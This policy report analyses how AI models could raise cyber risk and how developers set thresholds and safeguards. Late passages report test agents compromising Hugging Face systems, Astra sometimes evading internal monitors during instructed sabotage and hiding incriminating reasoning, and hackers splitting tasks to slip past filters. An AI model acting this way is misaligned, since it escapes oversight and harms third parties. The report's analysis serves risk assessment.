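Halstead and Righetti need far fewer estimates. For each of their five classes of attacker, they multiply capability by willingness to get *p*, the chance that the class releases a destructive worm in a given year. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker in the class could do it. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would do it if able. They combine the classes as

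chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so their product is the chance that none of them does. Adding the five chances of attack would count a year more than once if several classes attacked in it. If two classes each had a 50% chance of attacking, adding them would give 100%, but the true chance of an attack is 75%.

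Multiplying the result by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage for the year. Halstead and Righetti calculate this with and without the new AI capability, and the difference is the marginal risk. They count only the first major worm, because it would change the risk of later ones in ways that are hard to predict. It might frighten companies into improving their security, or it might inspire imitators.

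The AI capability, "Elite Exploit Uplift", means that a study finds access to frontier AI lets 25% of TA2 attackers (skilled individuals) find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. The formula assumes that the developer has released the model openly without safeguards, and it leaves out any benefit to defenders, who could use the same model to find and fix flaws first. SaferAI's models make similar assumptions, so both methods could overstate the risk from a model that only selected customers can use.

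Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry stopped early because of its kill switch, and Russia designed NotPetya to limit the damage to Ukraine. They think either could have cost around $100 billion without these limits.

### The survey

Halstead and Righetti estimated capability and willingness themselves, and also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction. They invited 33 people, some of them cybersecurity specialists and the rest "superforecasters", who had done very well in past geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Respondents received about $700 on average.

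Thirteen superforecasters replied in each round, the first in July and August 2025 and the second in December and January. Eight specialists replied in the first round but only four in the second. Respondents had a 16-page summary of the research, which left out the researchers' own estimates so as not to influence their answers. They didn't discuss their answers with one another. Some of the specialists had commented on drafts of the report, so they weren't entirely independent of it.

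In the risk model, expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide margins of error. Respondents to the first round also estimated the total risk without dividing it into parts. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if attackers had Elite Exploit Uplift. Their median estimate of the total damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

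The direct estimates are higher partly because they cover every worm in the year. Both approaches found a large increase, which is reassuring, but many of the same people supplied both sets of answers after reading the same summary, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from separate groups.

### How much depends on willingness

The main disagreement in the survey was about who would want to release a worm. The table shows how much this matters, using a simplified version of the formula. It assumes that AI gives everyone an elite exploit but doesn't help with the rest of the worm, and that an attack causes $10 billion in damage. The first four rows contain Halstead and Righetti's estimates of capability and the three sets of willingness figures they report, but the totals are not from their study.

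| | Able to build the worm, given an exploit | Willing: Halstead and Righetti | Willing: median specialist | Willing: median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA2 (skilled individuals) | 8% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3 (groups of ten) | 33% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4 (states such as North Korea) | About 100% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5 (the most capable states) | About 100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of an attack in a year | | 14% | 79% | 50% |
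| Expected damage | | $1.4 billion | $7.9 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Increase due to AI, if only TA5 states could do it before | | $1.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.5 billion |

The table leaves out hobbyists (TA1), who are very willing but presumably even less able than skilled individuals to finish the worm. All three increases fall between $1 billion and $10 billion, but they depend on the assumed damage and would be ten times larger if an attack cost $100 billion.

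In the column with Halstead and Righetti's figures, about half the risk comes from skilled individuals, while in the column with the specialists' figures, most of it comes from states. Which figures a developer believed would therefore affect how much it worried about members of the public misusing its model, compared with foreign governments.

The specialists' high figures for states come from the second round of the survey, in which only four of them took part. Halstead and Righetti base their lower figures on the historical record. For example, a TA5 state has released one such worm, NotPetya, in about 26 years, which suggests a chance of 4% a year. They have low confidence in this kind of estimate. It also doesn't show whether a state that didn't attack in a given year was unwilling or unable to. To estimate North Korea's willingness, they assume that it could have released a major worm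 at any time between 1998 and 2009, when individuals and criminal groups could, and conclude that its willingness was at most 8% a year. But North Korea founded its main hacking unit only in 1998, so it may have been unable to release one for part of that time.

### The missing number of attackers

The formula has no term for the number of attackers in each class, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. Willingness partly accounts for this, since a larger class is more likely to include someone who wants to release a worm. But once that chance is close to 100%, adding more willing attackers barely changes the estimate.

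If each willing TA2 attacker has an independent 25% chance of being capable, the chance that at least one of them is capable is 25% with one attacker, 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) with five, and more than 99% with 20. The formula gives 25% in all three cases.

This happens because the formula treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so if one of them can't do the work, none can. But under the definition of Elite Exploit Uplift, a quarter of TA2 attackers succeed. If there are 10,000 of them, 2,500 could write an elite exploit, and if even a few of the 10,000 were malicious, at least one of those few could probably write one.

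The true risk is probably between the two calculations' results. Attackers' chances aren't independent, since they would all depend on the same AI model and face the same defences. Someone who can write the exploit might still fail to build the rest of the worm. But for large classes, the formula probably underestimates the risk.

SaferAI's method includes the number of attackers, so if the number of ransomware groups doubles, the expected loss doubles too. This works well for common crimes, where the total number of attacks matters. For a worm that might appear once in a decade, the chance of at least one such worm is more useful, and calculating it requires both the number of attackers and a formula like GovAI's.

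### Rough numbers and false precision

With data this poor, publishing any dollar figure is open to question. Halstead and Righetti cite research by Friedman and colleagues (2018) on how numerical estimates can convey more confidence than the evidence supports. A reader may remember "$1–10 billion" and forget that the survey had about 20 respondents. When experts disagree as much as they did about willingness, a median can also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

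Halstead and Righetti reply that the alternative is usually someone's intuition, which can be just as biased and is harder to check. If one expert calls the risk "serious" and another calls it "moderate", their estimates may match or differ a hundredfold. If they gave numbers, readers could see whether they disagree, and a model with several parts can show where they differ, as the survey did with states' willingness. Halstead and Righetti also give ranges and state their confidence in each estimate, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

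Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If modelers predict that cyberattack losses will rise tenfold and losses don't change, they have to explain why, while a prediction of a "significant" rise could be defended after almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where American regulators require that certain catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

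Risk is harder to estimate in cybersecurity than in aviation. Engineers can test an aircraft part thousands of times, but criminals adapt when defences improve. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group, Cl0p, that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as stealing their data, but now increasingly only steals data. Published statistics on cybercrime also vary so much between sources that a tenfold rise might be obvious but a doubling might not, and many of the plausible effects of AI are closer to a doubling.

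The case for rough numbers is still stronger than the case against them, provided that people use them for decisions that don't require precision. An estimate with a tenfold margin of error can show that a risk deserves attention or which assumption to investigate next, but not that one model is safe to release and a slightly more capable one isn't. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using the estimates to compare and rank risks. Even these comparisons need care, because simulated experts supplied most of the estimates and the narrowed ranges may have affected some scenarios more than others.

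### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Survey respondents also forecast when AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift. The median forecast was 2031 among specialists and 2029 among superforecasters. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative.

They don't think AI has crossed the line yet, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they say it is difficult to rule out that an equally capable open model without safeguards would cross it. Open models still seemed some way behind in the summer of 2026, judging by Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench. Nobody has published the study that the definition requires, with TA2 attackers working full-time for three months, so any claim that a model has or hasn't reached the line still rests on indirect evidence.

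The damage estimates assumed that attackers had this capability, regardless of when it arrived, so the failed forecasts don't directly undermine them. But the forecasts' failure makes the estimates more urgent. It is also a reason to trust the respondents less, since people who misjudged how fast AI would improve at writing exploits may also have misjudged how much it would help with building the rest of a worm.

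In October 2025, the best Cybench result that SaferAI's researchers used in their risk models was 55%, and they treated a perfect score as a future possibility. Within months, Claude models had saturated the benchmark, so a network that uses Cybench as its indicator would produce the same estimate for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and any stronger model. To use the method on current models, someone would have to choose harder benchmarks and ask the experts for new estimates.

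## Setting capability thresholds

A harm estimate with a tenfold margin of error is too imprecise to determine exactly how capable a model can become before it is too dangerous to release, but the developer still has to set a threshold. It is better to set it before the test results arrive, when nobody knows which threshold would delay a product.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold, based on compute, capability, outcome and risk.

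A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure this exactly before anyone has tested the model, but more compute doesn't always mean more danger. For example, Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That choice probably affected how well the model writes exploits, but a compute figure would not reflect it.

A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as writing a working exploit for the faulty print server using only the patch. This is the most common kind of threshold for cyber risk. It is a better guide to risk than a compute threshold, and testers can check whether a model has reached it, though they may measure the wrong skills.

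An outcome threshold starts from a harmful scenario, such as criminals shutting down a hospital's network, and depends on how much the model helps the attackers cause it. This connects the threshold to real harm. However, realistic scenarios are hard to write and test, and a list of them may leave out the attack that eventually happens.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood or size of the harm itself. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that adds more than $2 billion a year to the expected damage from worms. This is the most direct kind of threshold and the hardest to apply. In the previous section's simplified worm calculation, AI added $1.1 billion a year using Halstead and Righetti's figures for attackers' willingness and $4.4 billion using the specialists' figures, so the same model would pass or fail depending on whose guesses the developer used.

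The Forum suggests combining methods. A developer could use compute to decide which models need a closer look, then compare those models with a reference model to see whether their abilities have changed materially. The reference should stay fixed for some time, so that a series of small changes doesn't hide a large one.

### What each company's threshold covers

The table breaks down the wordings that the Forum listed as accurate in January 2026. The Forum included only thresholds where it saw consensus, so a company may have others.

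| Threshold | Attack steps | Attacker | Target | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and exploiting them | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Not specified | Gives material uplift and automates exploitation |
| Anthropic | Examples include zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions | Not specified | Not specified | Significantly enhances or automates attacks |
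| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Gives enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | A whole attack | Not specified | A large company's network with best-practice protection | Automates the attack |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days | Not specified | Popular, well-secured software | Does this before defenders can find and patch the flaws |
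| Meta, Cyber 3 | Large-scale fraud and scams | Not specified | Individuals or companies | Not specified |
| Microsoft, Medium | Low-level spoofing, phishing or social engineering | Low-skilled | Not specified | Partly automates separate tasks, but not the attack itself |
| Microsoft, High | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks; examples include zero-day exploit chains and complex malware | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Gives meaningful uplift |
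| Microsoft, Critical | Identifying and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or carrying out new strategies | Low-skilled for the vulnerabilities; expert and well-resourced for the strategies | Hardened targets for the strategies | Gives meaningful uplift, or makes the strategies possible |
| OpenAI, High | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened" targets for whole operations | Removes bottlenecks to scaling, including by automating this work |
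| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels, or whole attacks using new strategies | Not specified | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Works without human intervention, or from only a high-level goal |

Microsoft also has a Low level, for models that can help someone gather public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.

The Anthropic row is out of date because the company has replaced the policy it came from. Halstead and Righetti note that the 2026 version does not include cyber risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists later changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. None of the listed changes is specifically about cyber. Anthropic still restricts hacking in practice, and its generally available models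 block most cyber work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). But outsiders can no longer tell from the main safety policy which test result would make Anthropic tighten or relax those restrictions.

The OpenAI rows match OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change to cover safeguards across training and deployment and to better reflect future models. In November, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest. OpenAI was still using the framework's labels that month, when CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had given the new model its highest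 rating. OpenAI has changed its procedures faster than the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI has a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. Tier 3 is almost identical to Critical. Tier 2 closely follows High, but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. Tier 1 covers both models that offer no more than public resources and models that give material help with known attack methods.

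Only the Anthropic and Microsoft wordings mention malware development, and both use it as an example. Anthropic's policy no longer includes that wording. A model that became much better at writing malware could still cross the other thresholds by helping with a whole attack, but a developer that tested only the steps named in its threshold might not notice the improvement.

Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to connect to a test. The Forum classes it as a capability threshold, but it works more like a risk threshold because it depends on "additional expected harm". Even perfectly accurate test results wouldn't show whether a model had crossed it unless someone also estimated how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

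### Help for non-experts and attacks run by AI

Most cyber thresholds are variations on two ideas, according to the Forum. In one, the model substantially helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. In the other, the model runs an attack from start to finish without a person.

Measuring how much a model helps a beginner requires a controlled trial with people, while a cyber range is enough to measure the model's autonomy, at least on the simulated network. Because such trials are rare, a developer will usually know more about a model's autonomy than about its value to a beginner.

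A model that can attack a company after a one-line instruction also lets a beginner carry out that attack, unless setting up the software takes expertise or safeguards stop the request. But a model that can't run commands might still guide a beginner through one.

Some dangerous uses of AI neither help non-experts nor run without human intervention. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, AI did most of the tactical work, but the hackers were already skilled, and a person still approved some steps, though this took only a few minutes. A developer that interpreted "without human intervention" literally could exclude an attack because someone had approved a single step.

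### One model judged by every wording

A hypothetical model writes a working exploit for a known vulnerability in 90% of its attempts, but finds a new vulnerability in only 2% of its searches and has failed in all 20 of its attacks on hardened networks. The developer hasn't run a trial with people. The table shows how the model fares under each wording of the threshold, including Anthropic's old one.

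| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Yes | It gives material help with known methods of attack |
| Microsoft, Medium | Probably | It automates part of the work of exploiting vulnerabilities, though the wording is mainly about phishing |
| Microsoft, Critical | Probably | It could help a low-skilled person exploit major known vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft, High | Unclear | The attacks would have to be highly disruptive or destructive |
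| OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | Unclear | Exploits for known flaws might remove a bottleneck to scaling attacks |
| Anthropic, old wording | Unclear | It depends on what counts as "significantly" and "sophisticated" |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Someone would have to estimate the expected harm |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Unclear | The tests didn't cover fraud |
| Amazon | Probably not | It seldom finds new vulnerabilities |
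| Meta, Cyber 2 | Probably not | It seldom finds zero-days |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | No | It fails against well-protected networks |
| OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | No | It can't exploit many hardened systems or attack hardened targets |

The Microsoft results are strange because the model probably meets the highest threshold, Critical, while it's unclear whether it meets the one below. Critical covers meaningful help for a low-skilled person to "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities", and doesn't require the vulnerabilities to be new. A beginner could use an ordinary scanner to find companies that haven't patched a major flaw, then have the model write the exploit. Microsoft may have meant only new vulnerabilities, but a reviewer can't tell from the wording.

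OpenAI's High threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including" by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. If those are the only two ways to cross the threshold, the model probably hasn't crossed it. If they are examples, the developer has to ask whether a shortage of exploits for known flaws is also a bottleneck. It could be one for criminals who want to attack thousands of companies in the days after a patch appears.

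The two "probably not" answers depend on the cost of searching. If each search has an independent 2% chance of finding a new vulnerability, 100 searches have an 87% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who can afford 100 searches might therefore get a zero-day from a model that "seldom" finds them. Amazon doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets or how much they can spend. Most of the flaws might not be high-value, so testers would need to record what the model finds as well as how often.

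The model could also be dangerous without finding new flaws, since both 2017 worms used flaws that already had patches. The Forum reports that nearly every company treats discovering zero-days as a major marker. A separate marker for fast, reliable exploits of known flaws in widely used software would cover models like this one.

Even the 20 failures on hardened networks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and an attacker with enough money could try many more than 20 times. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under such a rule, most of the "unclear" answers in the table would become "yes". The rule is a sensible precaution, but a vaguer threshold will catch more harmless models, and defenders will lose access to useful tools more often.

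### Words without an agreed meaning

The Forum acknowledges that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" uplift have no agreed definitions, so each developer must judge how much help is too much. If two out of 100 beginners complete an attack without a model and six out of 100 complete it with one, one developer might report that the model triples a beginner's chances, and another that it helps only four more people in 100. In groups of this size, the difference could also be due to chance.

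Descriptions of the target cause similar problems. OpenAI's High threshold covers whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while Critical covers attacks on "hardened" ones. The difference determines whether safeguards must be in place during development or only before release, but the wording doesn't define the boundary between them. Meta is more specific, mentioning full patching and multi-factor authentication. The Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what counts as a security best practice, and any definition would need regular updates.

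OpenAI's cyber threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date by which they must exist, whereas its biological and chemical threshold uses tools available in 2021 as the comparison. If one model makes exploits easy to write and a better one follows a year later, a developer could argue that the second model removed no bottleneck, because the first had already done so. OpenAI probably didn't intend this reading, since it lists 2021 as an example of a baseline when it explains how it chooses which risks to track. Adding the date to the cyber threshold would rule this reading out.

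Amazon's wording describes someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. This is easier to test because testers could recruit people who match that description, which they couldn't do for a "non-expert". But unlike GovAI's definition of Elite Exploit Uplift, it doesn't specify the time allowed or the share of people who must succeed.

There are good reasons to keep thresholds somewhat flexible, though. Precise thresholds can become obsolete, as capture-the-flag scores did when models began to solve every task. They can also miss a model that falls just outside the definition, as Claude Mythos Preview did with its nearly elite FreeBSD exploit.

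A developer could use a broad threshold and a list of test results that would trigger a full review. OpenAI says it sets performance levels in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, then considers further evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and makes an overall judgement. If developers published those levels before testing, outsiders could see whether a company had ignored its own warning signs. They could still disagree with the final judgement, but the company would have to explain it.

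### Attackers who are already skilled

Most frameworks focus on people with little skill. The Forum says expert, well-funded groups might be less of a concern because they may get less immediate benefit from AI and may care more about international norms. The second reason seems to fit some governments better than ransomware gangs.

Suppose 100 skilled criminal groups each successfully attack 20 companies a year and cause $500,000 in damage each time, for a total of $1 billion a year. If AI lets each group attack ten times as many companies with the same success rate, the total rises to $10 billion, even if AI gives beginners no new abilities.

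The existing wordings partly address this problem. OpenAI's High threshold is about scaling attacks and doesn't specify the attacker's skill, so it could cover these groups. Microsoft's Critical threshold covers well-resourced experts, but only if the model helps them carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. The groups in the example might use the same strategy as before on more victims.

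To cover such groups, a developer could measure how many targets an experienced team can handle in a week with and without the model. This would also help with another question the Forum leaves open, which is whether to judge a model by its combined effect on many attackers or by what it allows one attacker to do.

### How much harm counts

Some company policies use a different level of harm from the law's. Halstead and Righetti put OpenAI's level at more than $100 billion, over a hundred times the $1 billion in California's SB 53. The gap may be wider, because OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

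Halstead and Righetti estimate that the damage from WannaCry roughly reached California's figure, while NotPetya's was well above it but far below OpenAI's. They think a worse version could have cost $100 billion, which still falls short of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". Such an attack might therefore count as severe under OpenAI's definition only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people, perhaps by shutting down hospitals.

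OpenAI uses both levels of harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. But its top cyber tier is almost the same as the one in the framework that uses the much higher level. The tiers would probably differ if OpenAI had worked out each threshold from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent. The company may believe that a model with these abilities could cause either level of harm. It may also have written the capability thresholds first and treated the dollar figures as a rough description of what it worries about.

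The words "single incident" also matter because they exclude harm spread across many attacks. The 100 criminal groups in the example above would add $9 billion in yearly damage, but no attack would cost more than $500,000, so an assessor who considered only the largest incident would miss nearly all of the added harm. Meta's threshold for widespread economic damage from fraud is better suited to harms that build up from many small crimes.

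A dollar figure also means little without a probability. A 10% chance of a worm causing $10 billion in losses has the same expected cost as a certain $1 billion loss, but only the worm could cause losses ten times California's figure. Developers therefore need to say whether they are limiting the worst plausible attack, the average yearly loss, or both.

The laws mostly require developers to have a process. According to Halstead and Righetti, New York's RAISE Act will require developers from 2027 to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as California's SB 53 already does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test for those risks and reduce them.

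The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show how they set capability thresholds. OpenAI's document for the code lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks, along with harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and chemical ones. The code also covers model security, so the document explains how OpenAI protects its models from theft and tampering. OpenAI defined its own cyber tiers for the document, which suggests that two companies could comply with the code while using quite different thresholds.

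### How long to count the costs

An estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, like the one from GovAI's worm model, becomes $500 million to $5 billion over six months and, if nothing changes, $10 billion to $100 billion over ten years. A developer could therefore make the same capability look tolerable or catastrophic by choosing a shorter or longer period.

Halstead and Righetti advise developers to count expected costs over up to about 6 to 12 months when they design capability thresholds. This makes sense if competitors would soon release something similar. Suppose a company withholds a model that would add $4 billion a year in damage, and an equally capable model with no safeguards appears nine months later. Withholding the first model would prevent about $3 billion in damage. Most of the later damage would probably happen anyway, so counting ten years of it as the result of one company's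 decision would be misleading.

Longer forecasts are also less reliable because defenders may fix the flaws that made a capability dangerous, and attackers may find unexpected uses for it.

Counting the harm from a release over only a short period can leave some of it out. If a developer is two years ahead of everyone else, its release could help attackers for two years. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the developer can't correct the mistake if competitors are slower than expected. A release may also speed up competitors by showing them what is possible. If each company counts only the months before the next one catches up, every release can look acceptable even though together they make attacks much more damaging. Regulators, who are responsible for the whole industry, may therefore need to count harm over a longer period than any one developer does.

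## Deciding on release and safeguards

Developers often have to act on test results before they know what the results mean. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, which it had never done with a model before. OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

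If OpenAI treats a harmless model as High, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards and its customers run into needless refusals, but it can loosen the safeguards later. If it treats a dangerous model as harmless, criminals may use the model for months before anyone notices. However, the label becomes less informative if a developer applies it to every model. By September, OpenAI was treating even GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model, as High.

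### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The table follows OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026. It starts with a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-6 Astra wasn't involved in that incident. Reinforcement learning, in the first row, is training by trial and reward.

| Date | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
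|---|---|---|
| July | Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face | Paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each project before restarting it; paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules; began monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
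| 18 August | It needed more evidence of alignment before its largest planned training run | Kept that run on hold and continued with smaller ones |
| 28 August | The new safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Announced that only a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber capabilities at first |
| 3 September | Its safeguards were good enough for release | Began releasing Astra |

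OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the 7 August finding the day after the company reached it. Over the next 25 days, OpenAI gathered the evidence for its final rating, including Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra completed the operating system attack within 12 hours. In the benchmark built from 20 recent browser flaws, it found and used two more that were previously unknown.

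OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 challenges modelled on software in its internal systems. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI says it has other layers of protection behind this software, but the result suggests that a model better at writing exploits is also harder for its developer to contain.

The published evidence doesn't quite match the definition of Critical. The definition mentions zero-day exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI describes only two such targets in its expert-led tests, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Little of the evidence concerns new attack strategies, the other way to meet the threshold. OpenAI could therefore have read the definition strictly and kept the rating at "cannot rule out". That would have changed little inside OpenAI, because it had already tightened its controls on 7 August.

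The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not to Astra's rating. OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its customers' models would have prevented the incident, which implies that the test agents ran without them. A threat model that starts at release would not have covered this harm, because no customer was involved.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. RAND's tests of Claude Code showed that an agent can do a lot in an hour.

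OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. The group relied on a report that OpenAI has published only in summary, because the full version could help attackers. The precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can examine much of the evidence that Astra is dangerous and much less of the evidence that the safeguards are adequate.

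### Anthropic's restricted releases

After Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed a very large improvement in exploit writing, the company gave the model to selected defenders in April 2026 instead of releasing it generally. It didn't block the defenders' cyber requests.

This is simple to enforce while there are few users, but it leaves out most people who have software to protect and gives Anthropic no income from ordinary customers who want the model for other work.

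In June, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Fable 5 offers the model's general abilities but filters restrict its offensive cyber work, while Mythos 5 makes more of the cyber ability available. The separate names help assessors, because a test result for one version is weak evidence of which requests the other will carry out. But both versions have the same underlying abilities, so someone who stole the weights could be equally dangerous with either.

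Anthropic took another approach with Opus 5 and avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. Someone who stole the model would get a less capable hacking tool, but so would a defender with permission to use it without filters. The consultancy Futurum Group reports in its analysis *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Anthropic and Google now both keep the most cyber-capable configurations of their latest models behind separate access tiers.

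### Putting safeguards at the right step

Blocking every request related to hacking would also block a great deal of harmless work. Dividing an attack into steps shows a developer where refusals would hinder attackers most. Payloads are cheap to buy, so refusing to write one achieves little against a criminal group with money, whereas refusing to write the exploit could stop the group.

OpenAI used three scenarios when it designed Astra's cyber safeguards: a worm that exploits a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, OpenAI considered whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money needed to find flaws, write reliable exploits, chain steps together and stay inside a network. It then allowed only users in a trusted access programme to run large-scale automated searches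 for flaws or develop chained exploits.

These restrictions fit Halstead and Righetti's view that the exploit is the main bottleneck for worms. They wouldn't be enough if someone leaked another elite exploit, as happened in 2017, because attackers would then need help only with the rest of the worm. A developer could decide in advance which other requests to restrict after a leak.

The trusted access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and Daybreak Red as access to specially trained models for work such as writing exploits. With Blue, Astra completes every request in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching flaws. Its completion rate rises from 2.4% to 92% for demonstration exploits, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on a client's systems.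 It still completes only 3.5% of the most sensitive requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completes 95%.

OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak users, makes them sign legal statements about how they will use the models, and monitors their accounts. From September 2026, it also required individual users to have hardware security keys. Account security matters because an attacker who took over a defender's account would get the defender's access.

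The GTG-1002 hackers divided their attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own, so a developer has to check what an account is doing over time as well as each request. OpenAI assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns. It applies broader refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, and in serious cases suspends or bans them.

Autonomous agents need further limits because they could cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or stop the task. This monitoring happens while the agent works, so the agent might do something harmful before the system stops it. OpenAI also advises security teams to run agents in isolated environments and define which systems the agents may access.

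This protection could weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage undetected, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules, but most of the evidence for both findings comes from artificial tests.

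### The cost to defenders

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in a popular operating system. Defenders have to decide which flaws to fix first, and a working exploit is some of the best evidence that a flaw is dangerous. If the model refuses to write one, they may spend weeks on a flaw that nobody could have exploited.

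A filter that is usually right can block more requests from defenders than from attackers when defenders make most of the requests. Suppose defenders make 9,900 requests for help with exploits and attackers make 100. A filter that stops 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 5% of the defenders' will block 95 requests from attackers and 495 from defenders, so about five out of six blocked requests will be legitimate. Verifying users' identities reduces this problem by giving the developer information that the request doesn't contain.

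Safeguards can also disrupt the work of people who have nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards could interrupt unrelated work and long-running tasks. In some products the user can review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

It is hard to tell how much defenders lose. OpenAI quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company, as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't completed after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose this customer for an announcement, so the example doesn't show the typical benefit. A trial that gave similar security teams different levels of access and counted the flaws each team fixed would provide better evidence.

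### What GovAI's respondents thought of release policies

In the first round of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents how two policies would change the risk from destructive worms, assuming AI had reached Elite Exploit Uplift. The baseline for both was releasing the model's weights openly without safeguards.

Under the first policy, the developer keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse requests to find flaws or write exploits, and protects it against jailbreaks. The developer's security can stop most individual hackers from stealing the weights, but probably not a capable state.

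Under the second, the public gets a model with the same safeguards for four months. Meanwhile, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted bug-hunting organisations get a version without refusals. The developer then releases the weights to everyone, without safeguards.

The median specialist and the median superforecaster both expected each policy to reduce the risk. But respondents disagreed greatly about how much, and specialists disagreed about which policy was best. The survey is too small to settle either question.

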